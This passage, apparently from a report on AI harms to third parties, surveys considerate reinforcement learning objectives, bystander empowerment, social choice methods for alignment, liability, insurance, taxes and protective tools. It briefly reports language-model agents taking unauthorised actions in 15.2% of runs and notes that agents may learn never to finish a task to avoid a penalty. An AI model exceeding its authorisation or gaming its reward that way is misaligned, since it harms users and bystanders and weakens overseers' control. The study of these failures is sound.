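A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward mentions only the task, the agent has no reason to spare anything else. A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty for disturbing the world:

reward = task reward − β × distance from a baseline state

The baseline might be the starting state or the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and β sets the size of the penalty. Several versions measure the disturbance by what the agent itself could still do afterwards, which can miss harm to others. A robot that can climb kerbs can still get past a crate it leaves on the pavement, but a wheelchair user may be unable to.

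Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, used other agents' prospects instead. When the acting agent finishes its task and leaves the world in state s, its last reward is

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for that step and V(s) is the reward someone else can expect to collect from state s onwards. The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it averages over several possible V, each with probability P(V). The factor γ discounts later rewards. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's expected reward.

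In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop that had only one key. A variant of the formula counted the second agent's reward while both were working. With α₁ = 1, the results depended on α₂ as follows:

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
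| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key takes 1 point from the first agent and prevents the second from losing 90, so an α₂ of about 0.011 (1 ÷ 90) is enough to justify it. When α₂ is above 1, extra care moves 8 points from one agent to the other with no overall improvement.

Too much concern for one party can also hurt another. In a second example, Alice, Bob and the acting agent all want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 points if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives Alice no weight tramples them, and one that gives her a weight of 1 walks around. At a weight of 10, keeping Bob off the flowers is worth 20 × 10 = 200 points to the agent, so it gives up 50 points to build a fence. This protective constraint forces Bob to take the long way too, and his extra steps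 are the displacement.

The developer also has to choose how to combine different people's prospects. Alamdari and colleagues showed this with agents who take turns playing with a doll. If the acting agent maximises the average, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it considers only the worst case, it leaves the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. If it counts losses but not gains, it puts the doll back where it was, because any move would make someone worse off. These choices resemble the standards of total harm, distribution and rights, so the developer can't use the formula to decide which standard is right.

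The approach has practical problems too. An agent that expects a penalty at the end may learn never to finish. People's rewards may be on different scales, so an α₂ of 1 need not mean equal concern. The biggest obstacle is finding realistic values for V, which Alamdari and colleagues did not attempt. Their later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), discusses a robot chef that leaves milk for the next student in a shared kitchen, but contains no new experiments.

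#### Protecting bystanders' options

Another approach is to measure a bystander's empowerment, meaning how strongly the bystander's actions influence what happens a few steps later. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, which doesn't require guessing what the bystander wants. If a manager's scheduling assistant books every good meeting room, colleagues' calendars stay the same, but they have fewer choices of where to meet.

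Yang and colleagues tested simulated assistants in 400 randomly generated grids, where each assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued separate goals. How often an assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment depended on its abilities and objective. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander in place, one trained to infer and serve the user's goal did so in 96% of grids, the highest rate in the study, while one trained to increase the user's own empowerment did so in 27%, the lowest. The researchers suspect that the second assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already allowed for random movement. A developer may therefore be able to reduce harm to bystanders without mentioning them in the objective.

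The baseline assistant acted at random, which makes the results harder to interpret. In some grids, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. A random assistant might move it by accident, so some of the measured loss is a failure to rescue the bystander and would not have appeared against a baseline with no assistant.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where a user-only assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the joint objective increased it in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic on a busy street.

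#### Language-model agents

Work on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects rather than trained agents to avoid them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does train coding assistants with an empowerment objective, but the objective covers only the user. An agent that gives its user more control over a shared system could leave the user's colleagues with less control.

Some evidence suggests that agents can do less damage without becoming less useful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that 11 models caused unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The rate varied by a factor of 4.7 among models that completed about the same number of tasks. It reached 38.8% on ambiguous tasks, so agents might avoid many of these errors by asking a question before acting. However, these figures exclude harm that the user authorised.

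Instructions are the easiest thing to change. But in the tractor simulation by Brazilek and colleagues, some models protected fewer animals when the moral briefing also included facts about the tractor, so a company should test such an instruction with the rest of the prompt.

### Objectives with several parties

A considerate agent still has one main goal, but a developer could instead build a system that serves several people from the start. Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues studied this in 2020 as a multi-principal assistance game, in which a robot acts for several people and must learn from their behaviour what each of them wants. People who know the robot is learning may act misleadingly to pull it towards their own preferences. Fickinger and colleagues explored whether people would mislead the robot less if it meant making choices that were bad for them.

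In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that AI developers should draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn conflicting preferences into decisions. The theory can help developers decide whom to ask for feedback and how to combine it. Developers already make these choices, often without saying so. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and the developer trains a model on the pooled results.

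*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its model, this is equivalent to picking a random labeller for each question and following that person's choice. Whoever selects the labellers therefore decides whose preferences count.

#### Floors and bounds

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each person n by a vector θₙ, which records how much the person cares about each feature of a decision. A second vector, ψ, summarises what the deployed model does. The person's welfare is the product θₙ · ψ, where zero means that the person does as well as if the model chose at random. They use this to define three things:

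- The **participation externality** of person n on person m is θₘ · (ψ − ψ₋ₙ), where ψ₋ₙ is what the model would have done if it had been trained without n's data. A negative value means that n's participation left m worse off.
- A **welfare floor** requires θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ for every person. The best model that meets the floors is also the one that maximises total welfare after giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below them.
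- An **externality bound** limits how far the combined welfare of everyone except n may fall below a reference level. When the limit binds, everyone else's weight rises and n's does not, so n has less influence relative to the others.

Suppose the robot company asks three people about two of its robots' habits. Ana and Ben are customers, and Cal uses a wheelchair. The numbers show what each person gains if the robots always do something:

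| | Wait on the pavement during unloading | Give way on narrow pavements |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | −2 |
| Ben | +2 | −1 |
| Cal | −3 | +2 |

If the robots never do it, the signs reverse, and if they do it half the time, everyone gets zero. Adding up the columns gives +3 for waiting and −1 for giving way, so the highest total comes from robots that always wait on the pavement and never give way:

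| Method | Wait on the pavement | Give way | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Always | Never | 6 | 3 | −5 | 4 |
| Floor of 0 for everyone | 5 times in 6 | Always | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Externality bound, with random choice as the reference | Always | Always | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| A random person decides each time | 2 times in 3 | 1 time in 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.67 | 1.33 |

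The floor has the same effect as doubling Cal's weight. The column for waiting then adds up to 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, so the company can reduce waiting until Cal reaches his floor. The column for giving way becomes −2 − 1 + 4 = +1.

The externality bound instead limits anyone who gains at the others' expense. When the total is highest, Ben and Cal together get −2, below the zero they would get from random choices, so the limit on Ana binds. Keeping Ana's weight at 1 and raising Ben's and Cal's to 3 produces the third row. Cal is much better off than before but still below zero, because the bound applies to Ben and Cal's combined total, so Ben's gain can offset Cal's loss.

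A participation externality doesn't show who is at fault. Under the floor, Cal's presence reduces Ana's gain by 5.33 and Ben's by 2.67, because without him the robots would go back to the first row. His externality is therefore −8, although he gets nothing and they both still gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where including the few people who needed the floor left everyone else worse off. A company that penalised people with the most negative externalities would therefore be penalising those it had just protected.

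The choice of reference matters just as much. If the company used the first row as the reference for the externality bound, it couldn't change anything for Cal's sake, because any change would leave Ana and Ben worse off as a pair.

#### Exaggerated preferences

People can gain by overstating what they want. If Cal triples his numbers to −9 and +6, the method that maximises the total has the robots always give way and never wait on the pavement. Cal's true welfare rises from −5 to +5, while Ana's and Ben's fall to −6 and −3. Cal can also gain under the floor by reporting −3.5 for waiting instead of −3, which leaves him with 0.29 instead of 0.

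RLHF has a similar weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when people's choices are partly random, a labeller gains by exaggerating the strength of their preferences. Letting a random person decide each time removes this incentive, because only the direction of a preference matters. But the method ignores how much people care. On four real datasets, its losses ranged from 16% of the best possible total for choices about kidney patients to 42% for the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas.

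The main test of the floors used data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under the highest-total method, under RLHF, and under a randomly chosen decider, some people did worse than if the model had answered at random. The floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare. These results were calculated from stated preferences rather than observed in people living with a system.

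The estimates of who affects whom are also imprecise. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's answers in half and estimated the externalities from each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for the kidney data but at only 0.39 for the chatbot data and 0.08 for the Moral Machine. An operator shouldn't reduce a particular person's influence based on estimates that unreliable.

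#### People and animals missing from the data

A floor protects only the people whose preferences the developer has estimated. If the company surveys its customers but not Cal, the robots always wait and never give way. Both customers are above their floors and the report lists nobody as harmed, but Cal still gets −5.

People and animals whose preferences aren't in the data can still benefit if the respondents care about them. The Moral Machine includes dogs and cats among the possible victims, so a respondent who would spare a dog gives it some protection. But the dog's safety counts only as a human preference, and no floor stops people from giving it up. A developer could assign preferences to the dog, or to a pedestrian who wasn't surveyed, and add a floor for them. An expert on injuries or animal welfare would probably choose those numbers better than the company would. The developer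 therefore has to list the affected parties before the survey.

### Prices and liability

These objectives help only if the developer wants to use them. Governments can give it a reason to by making it pay for the harm to third parties. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if the company was careful, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless.

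Suppose each of the 10 pedestrian injuries that the halt rule adds does $50,000 of harm, or $500,000 a year in total. Unloading in parking bays would protect customers equally well and prevent those injuries, at an extra cost of $300,000. If the company is strictly liable for all of the harm, it saves money by using the bays. If only 40% of injured pedestrians can prove that a robot was responsible, the halt rule costs the company $200,000, which is less than the bays would cost, so it keeps the rule.

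A court could correct for this by awarding 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times the harm, or $125,000 for each proven injury. That works only if the court can estimate well how many victims never win a case. If nobody can trace the harm, no multiple is large enough. For example, when a bank's voice detector drives fraudsters to another bank, the new victims can't show that the fraudsters would otherwise have targeted someone else.

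A negligence rule could leave even traceable harm uncompensated. If a court decides that stopping for customers is a reasonable precaution, the company pays injured pedestrians nothing, however many robots it puts on the street. Under strict liability, it pays for each injury, so it has to consider the size of the fleet as well as the design. Courts are still deciding what AI companies owe people who never used their products, including in the Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI.

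#### Why insurance leaves gaps

Liability also fails if the company can't pay. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose at most $20 million, so its expected payment is $20,000 a year.

A law that required insurance for the full $1 billion could close the gap. The insurer would charge about $1 million a year plus its costs, and the company would save money by becoming safer. This works only if the insurer can judge the risk, charges less for safer designs and has enough money to pay. Insurers have no record of new kinds of accident to base a price on, and one event can produce claims from many customers at once. For example, robotaxis might block roads across a city after an earthquake. Insurers tend to refuse such risks or cap what they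 will pay, which leaves victims to bear the rest. An insurer also has no reason to charge for harm that never leads to a claim.

#### Which company should pay

Often one company trains a model and another builds a product with it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one model provider and several competing customer firms. Competition generally pushes these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because its fees recover only part of the value that improvements to the model bring to every firm. Minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

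In Tsoy's model, an accident matters to a firm because it damages the firm's reputation or leads to a penalty. The model therefore leaves out harm to outsiders who can't impose either consequence, and a market could look safe by this measure while pedestrians continued to get hurt. Liability could turn that harm into a cost to the firms, and it would help most if it fell on whichever company could prevent the harm most cheaply.

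#### Taxes

A tax doesn't require a victim to prove anything. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that taxes on AI could discourage harmful activity, redistribute its gains and costs, and pay for regulators. To change behaviour, a tax must be based on something measurable that rises and falls with the harm.

If robots spend a million minutes a year standing on narrow pavements and cause $500,000 of harm there, the city could charge 50 cents a minute. The company would then move its robots to parking bays wherever that cost less. A flat fee on every delivery could raise the same amount but would give the company no reason to keep them off narrow pavements.

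Faivre and Cen make a similar point about data centres. Taxing their electricity use encourages them to use less, while taxing the capacity they reserve encourages them to predict their needs accurately. Ohio does something like the second through a tariff. Large data centres there must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This reduces the risk that households pay for power lines built for demand that never arrives. No protective constraint caused that problem, but the same kind of charge could apply to road space.

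Taxes can shift costs again. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and that the tax may burden people it was not meant for. A pedestrian who breaks a leg gets nothing from the tax unless the city uses the money for compensation. Faivre and Cen also consider taxes a poor fit for privacy losses and discrimination, which make up much of the harm that privacy and filtering rules can cause.

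### Action by outsiders

People affected by a system can sometimes protect themselves without the company's help. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) proposes "protective optimization technologies", which let them intervene from outside, for example by changing the system's inputs or surroundings.

They argue that outsiders may need such tools even if the company means well. The company chooses the settings θ* that maximise B̂, its estimate of the true benefit to society, B. The settings θ° would maximise B itself, so society loses B(θ°) − B(θ*). For small errors in the estimate, and under certain assumptions about the shape of B, the loss grows with roughly the square of the error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Leaving non-users out of B̂ is one way to make a large error. For example, a home-rental site could treat every guest fairly and still push up rents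 for the neighbours.

One of their case studies is about navigation apps that help drivers beat traffic, and the other is about loan applicants who want to correct their credit scores. A simple version of the traffic problem shows how a POT can move harm. The times below are invented:

| Route | At first | After Ashby adds speed bumps | After Birch adds them too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
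| Through Ashby | **17 minutes** | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Through Birch | 18 minutes | **18 minutes** | 22 minutes |

The app sends drivers along the fastest route. Ashby's speed bumps give its residents quieter streets, but the traffic moves to Birch. Once both villages have speed bumps, the app keeps drivers on the main road. Their journeys take three minutes longer than before either village had bumps, or more if the extra cars slow the main road. The bumps could also delay an ambulance on its way to someone in Ashby.

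The same could happen with credit. If a bank has a fixed amount to lend, applicants who learn how to raise their scores may get loans that would otherwise have gone to equally reliable people who haven't learned how. If the bank lends to everyone above a certain score, correcting one person's score needn't harm other applicants.

Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They would prefer POTs to eliminate or reduce harm, but where that isn't possible, they accept tools that shift it away from the people affected or expose what the company is doing. Shifting harm may be fair if the harm goes back to the company or the users who benefit, but it is much harder to defend if the harm falls on a less organised village. POTs also take time and skill, and animals can't use them. Anyone planning one should check it like any other protective constraint, starting with a list of whom it could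 affect.

### Matching the remedy to the route

The studies above didn't compare these remedies, so the matches below are judgements based on how each remedy works. A remedy can fail if it acts on the wrong part of the route. For example, training the delivery robots to be more considerate won't stop grocery shops from ordering twice as many.

| Route | Remedies likely to work | Remedies likely to fail |
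|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Reserve a minimum for outsiders, like the floor in the 10-unit taxi example, or charge for the scarce resource. A considerate objective can help if the system controls how much it uses. | A flat fee per use, which gives no reason to avoid the places where the resource is scarcest |
| Diversion | Extend the protection to the closest substitutes, for example by sharing the voice detector with other banks, or hide which targets have it. | Considerate objectives and liability, because the offender picks the new victim out of the system's sight and the harm is hard to trace |
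| Less care | Limit how far protected people can relax, for example by charging customers who keep the robot waiting for more than two minutes. | Making the system follow the same rule more reliably, which may encourage people to relax further |
| Wider use | Use strict liability or a tax that rises with total harm, or cap the size of the fleet. | A limit on harm per delivery or per mile, which the company can meet while total harm grows |
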